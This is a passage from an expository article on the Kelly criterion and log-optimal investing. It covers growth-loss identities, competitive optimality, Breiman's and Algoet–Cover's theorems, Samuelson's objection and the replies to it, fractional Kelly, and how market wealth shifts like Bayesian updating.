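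The bettor also gives up the chance to accept the null. The sequential tests Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s can end by accepting or rejecting the null, but *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) notes that the tests in this newer tradition stop only to reject. If the null is true, the tester may collect data indefinitely.

### An exact identity in continuous time

To show that the growth lost by holding the wrong portfolio in continuous time is exactly a relative entropy, Sharma starts from a portfolio π and asks what an investor would have to believe for π to be log-optimal. The answer is to keep the volatility matrix σ as it is and replace the true market price of risk, θ, with σᵀπ. Let P^π be the resulting distribution of price paths, and let W* and W^π be the wealth at time T of investors who start with the same amount and hold the log-optimal portfolio and π. Then

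E_P[ln(W*/W^π)] = D(P‖P^π) = ½ E_P[∫₀ᵀ |θ − σᵀπ|² dt].

The growth shortfall equals the relative entropy because both are ½|θ − σᵀπ|² per unit of time. The shortfall follows from the formula for continuous-time growth, and the relative entropy follows from Girsanov's theorem, which relates the probabilities of price paths under different expected returns.

The identity relies on several assumptions:

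- Brownian motions drive all prices, so there are no jumps.
- No risky asset duplicates a combination of the others.
- The volatility is the same under P and P^π.
- Investors can borrow, sell short and trade continuously without costs.
- Novikov's condition and related integrability conditions hold. These limit how large θ and the portfolio's exposures can become, and exclude markets with no equivalent fair distribution, which matter for relative arbitrage.

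For the all-cash portfolio, σᵀπ is zero. Under P^π, no asset then has an expected return above that of cash, so P^π is fair. By the identity, the log-optimal portfolio's growth advantage over cash is therefore the relative entropy from P to this fair distribution. For the stock with an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, θ is 0.25 and the advantage is ½ × 0.25² = 3.125% a year.

An investor who puts 75% of their wealth into that stock, instead of the optimal 125%, acts as if its excess return were 3% and loses 0.5% a year in growth. Sharma also proves a reverse identity: under P^π, the expected growth of π exceeds that of the truly optimal portfolio by D(P^π‖P). When θ and σᵀπ are deterministic, the two relative entropies are equal. The 75% investor therefore expects to outgrow the optimal portfolio by 0.5% a year, although their expected growth under the true distribution is lower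 by the same amount.

Sharma's equations also imply that W*/W^π equals the likelihood ratio between P and P^π on every price path, not just on average. One investor's lead over another therefore measures the evidence against the trailing investor's beliefs. This evidence can accumulate very slowly. The 125% investor would need about 600 years on average to become 20 times as rich as the 75% investor, and about 96 years to become 20 times as rich as someone who held only cash.

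## What log-optimality guarantees in one period and in the long run

By the numéraire property, the expected ratio of any rival's wealth to the log-optimal investor's wealth is at most 1. This limits how often and by how much a rival can get ahead, both in a single period and over many. The limits hold if the log-optimal investor knows the probabilities and the rival chooses from the same assets with no better information.

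Let R* be the log-optimal investor's gross return in one period and W*ₙ their wealth after n periods. Let R and Wₙ be the same quantities for a rival. Both investors start with one unit of money.

### The chance of a large lead

Suppose a rival has probability q of finishing a period with at least t times the log-optimal investor's wealth. The ratio R/R* is never negative, so its expected value is at least tq. But its expected value is at most 1, so q is at most 1/t:

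P(R ≥ tR*) ≤ 1/t.

This is Markov's inequality applied to the ratio, so the rival has at most a 50% chance of finishing twice as rich and at most a 1% chance of finishing a hundred times as rich.

Some rivals reach this limit. On the 60/40 coin, the log-optimal player stakes 20% of his wealth, so each toss multiplies it by 1.2 or 0.8. A rival who stakes everything doubles his wealth or loses it all. After one toss, he has a 60% chance of being 5/3 times as rich as the log-optimal player, which is exactly 1/t for t = 5/3. If he stakes everything on ten tosses in a row, he has a 1 in 165 chance of being 165 times as rich as the log-optimal player, and is otherwise broke.

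The inequality allows a rival to finish slightly ahead most of the time. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the log-optimal stake on heads at even odds is 80% of wealth. A rival who stakes 81% has 1.81 after heads, against the log-optimal bettor's 1.80, and 0.19 after tails, against 0.20. The rival finishes ahead 90% of the time, by about half a percent.

### A contest for the larger fortune

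Bell and Cover (1980), in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, studied a contest in which two investors each start with one unit and try to finish with more than the other. Before investing, each may exchange their unit for a nonnegative random amount with an expected value of at most 1, for example by gambling at fair odds. The best policy for both is to exchange the unit for an amount U, distributed uniformly between 0 and 2, and invest U in the log-optimal portfolio. No rival can then win with a probability above 1/2.

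The proof again uses the expected ratio. Let V be the amount the rival invests after his own exchange. He finishes level or ahead if VR ≥ UR*, which means that U is at most

Z = V × R/R*.

Given Z, the chance of this is Z/2, or 1 if Z is above 2, so it is never more than Z/2. The exchanges are independent of the market, so the rival's overall chance is at most

½E[Z] = ½E[V] × E[R/R*] ≤ ½.

Against an opponent who randomises in this way, the rival who stakes 81% on the 90% coin wins exactly half the time. Heads puts him half a percent ahead, which raises his chance of winning by 0.28 percentage points, and tails puts him 5% behind, which lowers it by 2.5 points. The two effects cancel because heads is nine times as likely as tails.

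The random amount has to be hard to anticipate. Hoefkens (2021), in *Competitive Investors*, gives the example of an investor who flips a fair coin for 0 or 2. A rival who arranges to hold slightly more than 0 or slightly more than 2, with nearly equal probability, beats the investor about three times in four. Hoefkens also proves that the uniform distribution from 0 to 2 is the only optimal one.

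Exchanging one unit for U lowers expected log wealth by 0.443 bits, more than the log-optimal player expects to gain in 15 tosses of the 60/40 coin. But an investor competing over many periods needs to make the exchange only once, so it does not affect the long-run growth rate.

In their 1988 paper, Bell and Cover let both investors watch each other's results and randomise again before every period. Even then, a rival cannot raise his overall chance of winning above a half by taking a risk early and adjusting his stakes to the results. With the best randomisation on both sides, an investor with u times the other's wealth wins with probability 1 − 1/(2u) if ahead and u/2 if behind. Getting 50% ahead raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, but falling 50% behind lowers it to 1/4. Early risks do not improve the rival's overall chance because the expected ratio of his wealth to the other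 investor's cannot rise above 1.

Bell and Cover also considered other prizes that increase with the ratio of the investors' fortunes. The log-optimal portfolio is best for all of them, and only the randomisation depends on the prize. For example, if each investor's prize is their share of the combined wealth, neither should randomise, because a tiny lead increases the prize only slightly.

Bell and Cover concluded that good short-term and long-run performance do not essentially conflict. This is true in their contests, where investors can gamble their capital before buying shares, but few real investors would do that. Without the initial gamble, a log-optimal investor can lose to a slightly different portfolio nine times out of ten.

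### Independent returns and adaptive rivals

Kelly's proof that the log-optimal gambler eventually gets ahead covered only rivals who bet the same fractions every round. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed a rival's bets to depend in any way on past results. He assumed the rounds are independent and have the same finite set of possible outcomes.

Breiman proved that Wₙ/W*ₙ, the ratio of a rival's wealth to the log-optimal investor's, converges with probability one to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. The rival's growth shortfall in each round is the best expected log return minus his own. If he never risks losing everything, W*ₙ/Wₙ grows without limit exactly when his shortfalls add up to infinity.

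On the 60/40 coin, a stake that differs from the best one by a small amount d lowers the growth rate by roughly an amount proportional to d². If a rival's error on toss n is proportional to 1/n, his shortfalls are proportional to 1/n² and have a finite sum, so his wealth stays within a finite factor of log-optimal wealth. If his error is proportional to 1/√n, his shortfalls are proportional to 1/n, and their sum is infinite. The ratio of log-optimal wealth to his wealth then grows without limit, although the two have the same long-run growth rate.

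### The time to reach a goal

Breiman also asked how long it takes to reach a given level of wealth. Let w* be the best expected log return per round. Under any strategy, expected log wealth rises by at most w* per round, so multiplying wealth by x takes at least log(x)/w* rounds on average. The log-optimal gambler takes only slightly longer, because the last win may carry them past the goal. On the 60/40 coin, they overshoot by at most log₂1.2 = 0.263 bits, or about nine tosses of average growth, so no other strategy can reach a goal more than about nine tosses sooner on average than the log-optimal one.

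Multiplying wealth by 1,000 takes about 350 tosses on average with a 20% stake and about 460 with a 10% stake. A temporary mistake causes only a fixed delay. A player who stakes 10% for the first 100 tosses and 20% from then on reaches a distant goal about 25 tosses late on average. Breiman showed that, as the goal becomes more distant, a rival's expected delay approaches the rival's total expected shortfall divided by w*, provided that the log-optimal gambler's possible log returns are not all multiples of one number.

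*Asymptotic minimization of expected time to reach* (2020) extends this kind of result to a market where the investors' own decisions determine the prices.

Overshooting matters more when the goal is nearby. Breiman conjectured that the fastest strategy is to bet log-optimally below some threshold and, above it, to bet just enough to reach the goal with one win. Hayes (2011) disproved this in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*, using a bet on a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time and pays 2 to 1 on heads. The log-optimal stake is half of current wealth, which doubles the gambler's money on heads and halves it on tails.

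If the gambler starts with 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of the goal, log-optimal betting takes 3, 6 or 9 tosses on average, and no strategy is faster. If the gambler starts with 7/18 of the goal, log-optimal betting requires two more wins than losses, which takes six tosses on average and leaves the gambler well past the goal. Breiman's rule lowers this average to 4⅔ tosses for any threshold that could be optimal. Hayes found a strategy that averages 4⅓ tosses. The gambler first stakes 5/36 of the goal, which leaves them with either 2/3 or 1/4 of it, both good positions to continue from.

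When both the target and the deadline are fixed, log-optimal betting can be much less likely to succeed than the best strategy, as the comparison with classical tests showed. Breiman proved that the largest gap between their chances of success, over all targets, shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows. The gap shrinks slowly and is still about eight percentage points after 10,000 tosses.

### Any sequence of returns

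Markets have trends, crises and periods of high volatility, so their returns are not independent draws from one distribution. In *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, Algoet and Cover dropped the assumption that returns are independent and identically distributed. Their investor chooses a new portfolio each period to maximise the expected log return given everything known so far. A rival investor may use any strategy that uses no future information.

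The Kuhn–Tucker conditions hold in each period given the past, so the rival's next return relative to the log-optimal one has a conditional expectation of at most 1. Multiplying by the current wealth ratio gives

E[Wₙ₊₁/W*ₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ Wₙ/W*ₙ.

Probabilists call a quantity with this property a supermartingale. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler whose games are never favourable. Since the ratio starts at 1, its expected value is at most 1 after any number of periods.

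It follows that the rival's long-run growth advantage is at most zero. With probability one,

lim sup (1/n) log₂(Wₙ/W*ₙ) ≤ 0.

The lim sup is the highest level to which the average advantage keeps returning, so the statement holds even if that average never converges. The proof has three steps.

1. Choose any small positive number ε. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the rival is ahead by a factor of at least 2^(nε) after n periods is at most 2^(−nε).
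2. These probabilities form a geometric series, so their sum over all n is finite. For ε = 0.01 bits, it is about 144.
3. The sum is an upper limit on the expected number of periods in which the rival has such a lead. If that expected number is finite, the actual number is finite with probability one. This is the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

After some point, the rival's average growth advantage stays below ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the lim sup of this advantage is at most zero. The same argument works with n² in place of 2^(nε), because the sum of 1/n² is also finite. The rival's wealth therefore eventually stays below n² times that of the log-optimal portfolio, a much tighter bound than the exponential one.

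The probability that the rival is *ever* at least λ times as rich as the log-optimal investor is also at most 1/λ. To see why, suppose he switches to the log-optimal portfolio as soon as he has that lead. His lead then stays the same, so he still has it at any later date, and Markov's inequality limits the probability of that to 1/λ.

An expected ratio of at most 1 does not show that a rival is worse. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, pointed out that many poor strategies have an expected ratio of exactly 1. One of them is staking everything on every toss of the 60/40 coin, which leaves the player broke with probability one. The reverse ratio, W*ₙ/Wₙ, does distinguish the strategies. For independent returns, they proved that its expected value is at least 1, and that it equals 1 only if the rival's returns have matched the log-optimal ones in every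 period.

### Growth in a stationary market

The result for arbitrary returns compares two investors but does not show how fast either one's wealth grows. Algoet and Cover answered that question for stationary, ergodic markets. A market is stationary if the probability of any pattern of returns is the same whenever the pattern starts, and ergodic if long-run averages over a single history equal expected values.

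In such a market, log-optimal wealth grows at a constant rate with probability one:

(1/n) log₂W*ₙ → w_∞,

where w_∞ is the best expected log return for someone who knows the infinite past. No strategy that does not see the future can grow faster. Algoet and Cover call this the asymptotic equipartition property, after a theorem about entropy that it generalises.

Suppose a stock doubles or halves each period and repeats its last move 60% of the time. The last move works like a tip that is right 60% of the time, which raises the best growth rate from 0.085 to 0.114 bits per period. Earlier moves add no further information, so w_∞ is 0.114.

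In general, though, the whole past may matter. The investor then has a longer history to use each period, so their log returns do not form a stationary sequence and cannot simply be averaged. Algoet and Cover's proof compares this investor with two others.

- A forgetful investor uses only the last k periods.
- The actual investor uses every period since the start.
- An imaginary investor also knows the infinite past before the start.

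After the first k periods, the forgetful and imaginary investors each apply the same rule to the same amount of history every period, so their average log returns approach the expected values, w_k and w_∞. The forgetful investor has no long-run growth advantage over the actual investor, who knows at least as much. The actual investor likewise has no advantage over the imaginary one, so the actual investor's growth rate must lie between w_k and w_∞.

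As k increases, w_k rises towards w_∞ because the probabilities of the next returns given the last k periods approach the probabilities given the infinite past. However, a small change in probabilities can cause a large change in the best growth rate if returns can be extremely high or low. To handle this, Algoet and Cover divide all returns by the return of a fixed portfolio. This removes the part of growth that no investor can influence, and the rest is bounded and changes smoothly with the probabilities. The gap between w_k and w_∞ therefore closes, which leaves w_∞ as the only possible growth rate.

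If the market is stationary but not ergodic, the long-run growth rate can depend on chance. Suppose someone secretly picks a coin that lands heads either 60% or 90% of the time and tosses it forever. At even odds, a log-optimal bettor's wealth has a long-run growth rate of 0.029 bits per toss with the 60% coin and 0.531 with the 90% coin, the same as if the bettor had known the coin from the start. The bettor loses some growth while learning which coin it is, but the average loss per toss shrinks to zero.

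### The theorem about entropy

In a race, the result becomes the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, which extends Shannon's result on long sequences of independent symbols to stationary ergodic ones. Suppose each race has m horses that pay m-for-1. As in the betting on English text, final wealth is mⁿ times the fraction that has in effect ridden on the actual sequence of results. For the log-optimal gambler, that fraction is the sequence's probability, so

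W*ₙ = mⁿ × p(x₁, …, xₙ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

(1/n) log₂W*ₙ = log₂m + (1/n) log₂p(x₁, …, xₙ).

The left-hand side approaches log₂m − H, where H is the entropy rate: the entropy of the next result given the infinite past. Therefore

−(1/n) log₂p(x₁, …, xₙ) → H.

A long sequence of n results almost always has a probability of roughly 2^(−nH), where H is the entropy rate in bits per result. This is called the asymptotic equipartition property because the likely sequences have about the same probability, to first order in the exponent. For a coin that repeats its last result 60% of the time, H is 0.971 bits, so the wealth of a Kelly gambler who is paid 2-for-1 grows at 1 − H = 0.029 bits per toss.

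Algoet and Cover proved the entropy theorem directly in a companion paper, using the same three-way comparison with likelihood ratios in place of wealth ratios. Likelihood ratios also have an expected value of at most 1, so the same argument from Markov's inequality and the Borel–Cantelli lemma applies.

### Expected wealth, losses and small leads

The log-optimal investor does not necessarily have the highest expected wealth. On the 60/40 coin, a player who bets everything on every toss has the highest expected wealth but almost certainly goes broke.

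The log-optimal investor can also be behind on any particular date. A player who stakes 10% is ahead of the log-optimal player, who stakes 20%, about 30% of the time after 100 tosses, 19% after 300 and 6% after 1,000. The dispute over growth as an aim is partly about whether investors should be willing to wait that long.

Losses along the way can be large. A rival can hold cash, so if cash earns no interest, the limit on a rival's chance of ever getting far ahead also limits the chance of large losses. Log-optimal wealth has at most a 1/2 chance of ever falling to half its starting value, and at most a 1/10 chance of ever falling to a tenth. On the 60/40 coin, the chance of ever falling to half is between 40% and 50%. It is at least 40% because the expected ratio of cash to log-optimal wealth after each toss equals its current value, and each loss multiplies the ratio by only 1.25, so the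 ratio is below 2.5 when it first reaches 2 or more. Later losses can be just as severe. Four tails in a row cost the player 59% of their wealth, and the first such run takes about 63 tosses on average.

Finally, a rival with the same growth rate can stay ahead forever. Finkelstein and Whitley describe a player who stakes everything on the first toss and then copies the log-optimal player. On the 60/40 coin, he has a 60% chance of being permanently two-thirds richer. A more cautious rival who stakes 30% on the first toss and 20% from then on has a 60% chance of staying about 8% ahead and a 40% chance of staying 12.5% behind.

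Two fortunes with the same growth rate can also differ enormously in size. Finkelstein and Whitley compare a fortune that stays at 1 with one that grows like e^√n. Both have a growth rate of zero, but after 10,000 periods the second is e¹⁰⁰ times the first. The log-optimal investor may build up an unbounded lead like this over a rival with the same growth rate, but no rival can do so against the log-optimal investor, because with probability one the ratio of the rival's wealth to the log-optimal investor's never exceeds some finite number.

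## Whether long-run growth should be the aim

If a log-optimal investor knows the probabilities, they will almost certainly end up richer than any given rival with a lower growth rate. Economists and information theorists have argued since the 1960s about whether everyone should therefore invest this way. The case for doing so makes four assumptions about the investor:

- They reinvest all their wealth and care only about how much they have at some distant date.
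- That date is distant enough for the log-optimal portfolio to be almost certainly ahead.
- They know the probabilities well enough to find the portfolio.
- They should prefer a strategy that is almost certain to finish ahead.

We can calculate how long it takes for a log-optimal portfolio to be almost certain to be ahead, and how much growth an investor loses by using the wrong probabilities. But the claim that investors should prefer whatever is almost certain to finish ahead is about what people ought to want, and the economist Paul Samuelson rejected it.

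### Samuelson's objection

Kelly accepted that his theorem does not settle how to bet in a game that stops after N bets. The answer, he wrote, depends on how the gambler values a fortune relative to being broke. For games that never end, he said he would "assume" that the gambler maximises growth.

Samuelson (1971, reprinted 2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, argued that the best strategy depends on the investor's preferences, however long the game lasts. He agreed that the log-optimal investor is virtually certain to finish ahead in a long game. But economists usually assume that an investor maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a value to every level of final wealth. An investor whose utility is not logarithmic has a different best strategy from the log-optimal one.

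Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes three investors from Samuelson's letters. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm of his, and Harriet's is −1 divided by hers. On the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, Tom chooses his stake f to maximise

0.6√(1 + f) + 0.4√(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/√(1 + f) = 0.4/√(1 − f), so Tom stakes f = 5/13, or 38.5%. Dick stakes 20%, and the same calculation for Harriet gives 10.1%. Tom's wealth grows at 0.0015 bits per toss, compared with 0.029 for Dick's (0.001 and 0.020 in natural logarithms).

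The tosses are independent, so each one multiplies the expected square root of Tom's wealth by the same factor, the expected square root of a single toss's return. The stake that is best for one toss is therefore also best for 300 or a million. The table shows each investor's certainty equivalent for 300 tosses starting from $25, which is the guaranteed sum the investor would value as highly as playing.

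| Share staked on heads | Worth to Tom | Worth to Dick | Worth to Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | $4,900 | $2,350 | $526 |
| 20% | $194,000 | $10,504 | $25 |
| 38.5% | $3.2 million | $34 | less than a cent |

If Tom had to use Dick's stake, he would be as badly off as if he had lost $23.50 of his $25 before the first toss. Harriet would be exactly as well off using Dick's log-optimal stake as not playing, even if the game continued for a thousand years, because the expected ratio of cash to log-optimal wealth never changes.

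Samuelson thought Harriet's utility function fitted stock market data well. He opened his 1979 paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), by granting that an investor who maximises expected log wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one". At 89, he still called seeking the greatest probability of winning "a stupid desideratum" in Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money*. He also argued there that a long horizon alone is not a reason to hold more shares, though young people with good wage prospects may have other reasons to.

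### Near-certainty and averages

As the game gets longer, Dick becomes more certain to be richer than Tom, yet Tom values his own stake more and more highly compared with Dick's. Both can happen because the outcomes in which Dick is ahead contribute little to Tom's expected utility. After 300 tosses, Dick is ahead about 96% of the time, but those outcomes supply only about 5% of Tom's expected utility. About half of it comes from games with at least 208 heads, which happen about once in 2,000 games. The outcomes that matter most to Tom become rarer in longer games, but his wealth in them grows fast enough to make up for it.

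The ratio of Tom's wealth to Dick's approaches zero with probability one, and so does its square root. But the expected square root of Tom's wealth, divided by the expected square root of Dick's, is (1.0198/1.0150)ⁿ, which grows without limit. A limit carries over to averages only when very rare outcomes contribute little, which is guaranteed if the quantity is bounded. The square root of wealth has no upper bound, so that guarantee does not apply here.

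A forum post, *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility*, describes the same problem in terms of quantiles. Dick, the log-optimal player, eventually does better than Tom at any given quantile, but no single number of tosses is enough for all of them. Dick's median result is better almost from the start. His 90th percentile overtakes Tom's after about 180 tosses, and his 99th after about 590. At the level that only one player in a million reaches, it takes about 2,450. Tom's expected utility always depends mainly on quantiles that Dick has not yet overtaken.

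Harriet's utility, −1 divided by wealth, is bounded above by zero, but it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so rare disasters dominate her average utility. If utility is bounded in both directions, many strategies give nearly the same expected utility in a long enough game. Someone who only wants to become a millionaire will almost certainly succeed eventually with any constant stake between zero and 39%, so the long run gives them little reason to choose 20% in particular. Samuelson noted that their best strategy is to vary the stake, usually taking more risk than the log-optimal strategy when they are poor and less when they are rich.

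Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, warned against the subtler mistake of calculating expected utility from only the mean and variance of the logarithm of wealth. By the central limit theorem, this logarithm is roughly normal after many periods. The normal curve describes typical outcomes well, but Tom's expected utility depends on extreme ones. The approximation absurdly values a stake of 99.99% as if each toss were certain to multiply his wealth by about 13.7, although even a win only doubles it. The approximation does work if the horizon stays fixed and the investor trades ever more often within it, as in the continuous-time models.

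### Replies to the objection

Kelly wrote that his gambler's reason for maximising expected log wealth has "nothing to do with" the value the gambler puts on money. The reason is that logarithms add up over repeated bets. This explains where the logarithm comes from, but it is a reason to bet this way only if the gambler wants the highest growth rate.

Edward Thorp, who was the first to use the Kelly criterion at the blackjack table, recommends it in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) for properties such as the fastest growth and the shortest average time to a distant goal. Someone who values those properties has a good reason to follow him, but Tom and Harriet can accept every theorem he cites and still choose other stakes. Ziemba, who also defends the criterion, concedes that Samuelson's objections are theoretically correct. He also says that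 Tom bets too much and will eventually go bankrupt, which is wrong for this coin because Tom's growth rate is slightly above zero.

Cover's answer was competitive optimality. Bell and Cover wrote, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, that maximising expected log wealth follows from the investor's competitive goals and "has nothing to do with utility theory". Stiffelman argues that this result, which holds even over a single period, refutes Samuelson and makes log-optimal investing objectively best. But the result assumes that investors want to finish ahead of an opponent, and Samuelson objected that an investor may not want this, as with Tom, who would rather have a small chance of an enormous fortune than win most contests.

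Choosing whichever option is more likely to finish ahead can also produce circular preferences. Samuelson warned of the rule's "superficial attractiveness" in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Suppose that across three equally likely outcomes, gamble A pays $1, $2 and $3, gamble B pays $2, $3 and $1, and gamble C pays $3, $1 and $2. B beats A two times in three, C beats B two times in three, and A beats C two times in three. The rule gives no best choice, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. These cycles disappear in the long run for constant stakes with different growth rates, because the faster-growing one almost certainly finishes ahead.

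Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, gave a better reply in 1976 (Ziemba quotes a later restatement). Markowitz agreed with Samuelson about investors whose utility depends on final wealth in the same way at every horizon. But an investor might care about the growth rate they achieve and value a given rate equally over 10 years or 100. As the horizon lengthens, the achieved growth rate settles near its expected value, so the log-optimal portfolio becomes the best choice for such an investor even if their utility is not logarithmic.

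This reply meets the objection, but it requires an unusual preference. An investor might have to choose between growing at 2% a year for certain and an even chance of growing at 1% or 3.1%. Over 10 years, the certain option multiplies wealth by 1.22, and the gamble by either 1.11 or 1.36. Over 500 years, the certain option multiplies it by 22,000, and the gamble by either 148 or 5.4 million. An investor who cares only about growth rates must make the same choice over both periods. Samuelson called it arbitrary to maximise expected average compound return. Markowitz himself did not think his argument required the log-optimal portfolio for someone who has a finite life and will spend money soon.

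David Luenberger's 1993 reply also changes what the investor cares about. It considers an investor who compares infinite histories of wealth and ignores what happens in any finite period, including their own lifetime. Ziemba reports that such preferences lead the investor either to maximize expected log return or to trade off the mean of log return against its variance.

### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters argued in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) that it is a mistake to average over possible outcomes. The expected value of a bet is an average over imaginary copies of the gambler who all play at once. A real gambler plays one round after another with the same money, so the average growth rate over time is what matters. Physicists call a quantity ergodic if these two kinds of average agree. Wealth that compounds is not ergodic. A player who keeps staking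 everything on the 60/40 coin will eventually go broke, even though the expected value of their wealth grows with each round. Peters concluded that we need the logarithm because bets compound, and that letting people choose a utility function allows them to justify reckless behaviour.

Economists usually answer that expected utility weighs the possible outcomes of a single life by their probabilities, so it requires no imaginary copies. Tom can agree that his wealth will grow more slowly than Dick's over almost every long history and still prefer the small chance of a vast fortune. Peters's argument shows why expected wealth is a poor guide to what typically happens, but economists since Bernoulli have not used expected wealth as the general rule for choice.

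The time average also depends on how bets repeat. If winnings compound, maximising the time average means maximising expected log wealth. If winnings add up, as they do for Kelly's gambler who may bet only one dollar a week, it means maximising expected winnings. A single offer to play the St Petersburg game does not specify whether winnings compound or add up. One criticism in the discussion of *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility* is that Peters picks the function that makes the mathematics work.

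Some evidence suggests that people adjust their choices to how gains and losses accumulate. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which participants chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and roughly as if they had linear utility when these were added to it. A fixed utility function would not predict this change. But because the experiment concerns how people choose, it does not settle Samuelson's dispute with Kelly's followers about how they should choose.

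Caring about the long run does not single out the logarithm either. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the average log return by its standard deviation. A player with a higher ratio is less likely to be below their starting wealth at a distant date. On the 60/40 coin, the ratio is about 0.10 at a 20% stake and 0.20 at a 1% stake, and the best choice under the proposed measure is not to bet at all.

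### How long the long run is

Even an investor who does want to finish ahead may have to wait a long time. In continuous time, let δ be the difference between the true price of risk, θ, and the one for which a rival's portfolio would be optimal. The log-optimal investor's lead, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their fortunes, grows by ½δ² a year on average, and its variance grows by δ² a year. If δ is constant, the lead after t years is normally distributed, so the chance that the log-optimal investor is behind is

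Φ(−½δ√t),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With δ = 0.2, this is Φ(−1) after 100 years, or 16%. It takes about 270 years to fall to 5%.

Such a difference is easy to produce. For the stock with an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, θ is 0.25 and the log-optimal share is 125%. A rival who holds only 25% in the stock has δ = 0.2.

| Rival's share in the stock | Growth lost per year | Years until the log-optimal investor is 84% likely to be ahead | Years until 95% |
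|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.125% | 64 | 173 |
| 25% | 2% | 100 | 271 |
| 75% | 0.5% | 400 | 1,080 |
| 100% | 0.125% | 1,600 | 4,330 |

Gambles can be repeated much faster than years pass, but when the edge is small, the growth-optimal stake still takes many plays to pull ahead reliably. Thorp considers a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which that stake is 2% of capital. After 10,000 tosses, a player who stakes 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 1%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the growth-optimal strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead with risky investments, such as business ventures and speculative shares, and a moderate time when risk is low.

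Thorp replies that a long wait doesn't make the choice unimportant. If one game has an edge of 1.1% and another has 1.0%, a player needs about two million bets for an 84% chance of doing better in the first, yet nobody would choose the second. The comparison is only partly fair, because at the same stakes and odds the game with the larger edge is better for everyone, including Tom and Harriet. A log-optimal stake offers faster growth than a smaller one but also brings larger losses along the way.

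### Estimation error and fractional Kelly

Many investors who use the Kelly criterion hold only a fixed fraction c of the log-optimal stake and keep the rest in cash, which is called fractional Kelly. In continuous time, the excess growth rate over cash is c(2 − c) times its maximum, so half the log-optimal stake keeps three-quarters of the excess growth and double the stake keeps none. The table applies Thorp's formulas to the same stock, with wealth measured relative to cash.

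| Fraction of the log-optimal stake | Share of excess growth kept | Chance of ever falling to half of starting wealth | Years until 84% likely to be ahead of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 0.8% | 21 |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 28 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 64 |
| 150% | 75% | 79% | 256 |
| 200% | 0% | 100% | never |

Stakes of 50% and 150% of the Kelly stake grow equally fast, but the larger one is much riskier. An investor who cares about both growth and safety therefore has no reason to go above 100%. Below 100%, they have to decide how much growth to give up for safety, and they can't use the growth criterion to make that choice.

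Ziemba illustrates the choice with a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 trials starting from $1,000, the median result was $17,269 with full Kelly stakes and $8,043 with half. Full Kelly ended with more than $100,000 in 166 trials, and half Kelly in only one. But full Kelly also lost more than half of the starting money in about 84 trials, compared with 10 for half Kelly, and its worst result was $18.

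Choosing half Kelly for comfort means acting more like Harriet than Dick. Harriet's best stake is exactly half the log-optimal one in the continuous-time model, and slightly more than half on the 60/40 coin, at 10.1% instead of 20%. Samuelson defended this kind of choice.

Even Dick has a reason to bet less than the formula gives, because he has to estimate his edge. If his true edge is half his estimate, the stake he calculates is twice the right one and earns nothing above cash. Thorp expects stock market estimates to be too high more often than too low, because past success may come from luck or from searching through data, and because successful strategies attract competitors. He suggests staking between half the calculated amount and slightly less than all of it.

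The size of the problem depends on how much data an investor has. Suppose they know the stock's volatility, but estimate its excess return by averaging T years of past returns. Using the estimate as if it were correct costs them 1/(2T) in growth per year on average. With 16 years of data, this is 3.125%, which is the whole advantage that an investor who knew the true excess return would have over cash. The best multiple of the estimated stake is

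θ² / (θ² + 1/T),

which is 50% with 16 years of data and 86% with 100. Half the estimated stake would earn 1.56% a year above cash on average. This case for fractional Kelly needs no appeal to anyone's taste for safety, although an investor cannot calculate the exact multiple without knowing θ.

A small chance of disaster is especially hard to estimate. Ziemba describes an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai with an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of total loss. If the gain is exactly a doubling, the log-optimal stake is 97.5% of wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. If the chance of total loss were instead 10% and the chance of doubling were 71%, the best stake would be 75%, and an investor who staked 97.5% would lose more than half of the achievable growth.

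### Who ends up with the money

Another argument for log-optimal investing is that, whatever investors want, those whose wealth grows fastest will come to own most of the market, and their beliefs will determine its prices.

The process is easiest to follow in a betting market where everyone is a Kelly bettor. Suppose bettor k has a share wₖ of the total wealth and believes that outcome i has probability pₖ(i). Each bettor divides their money in proportion to their own probabilities, so the fraction of all money on outcome i is

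r(i) = Σ wₖpₖ(i).

This is the market's implied probability, and it is the average of the bettors' beliefs weighted by wealth. If outcome i occurs, bettor k's wealth is multiplied by pₖ(i)/r(i), and their new share is

wₖpₖ(i) / Σ wⱼpⱼ(i).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. Each bettor's share of the wealth acts as the probability that the bettor is right, and each result updates it.

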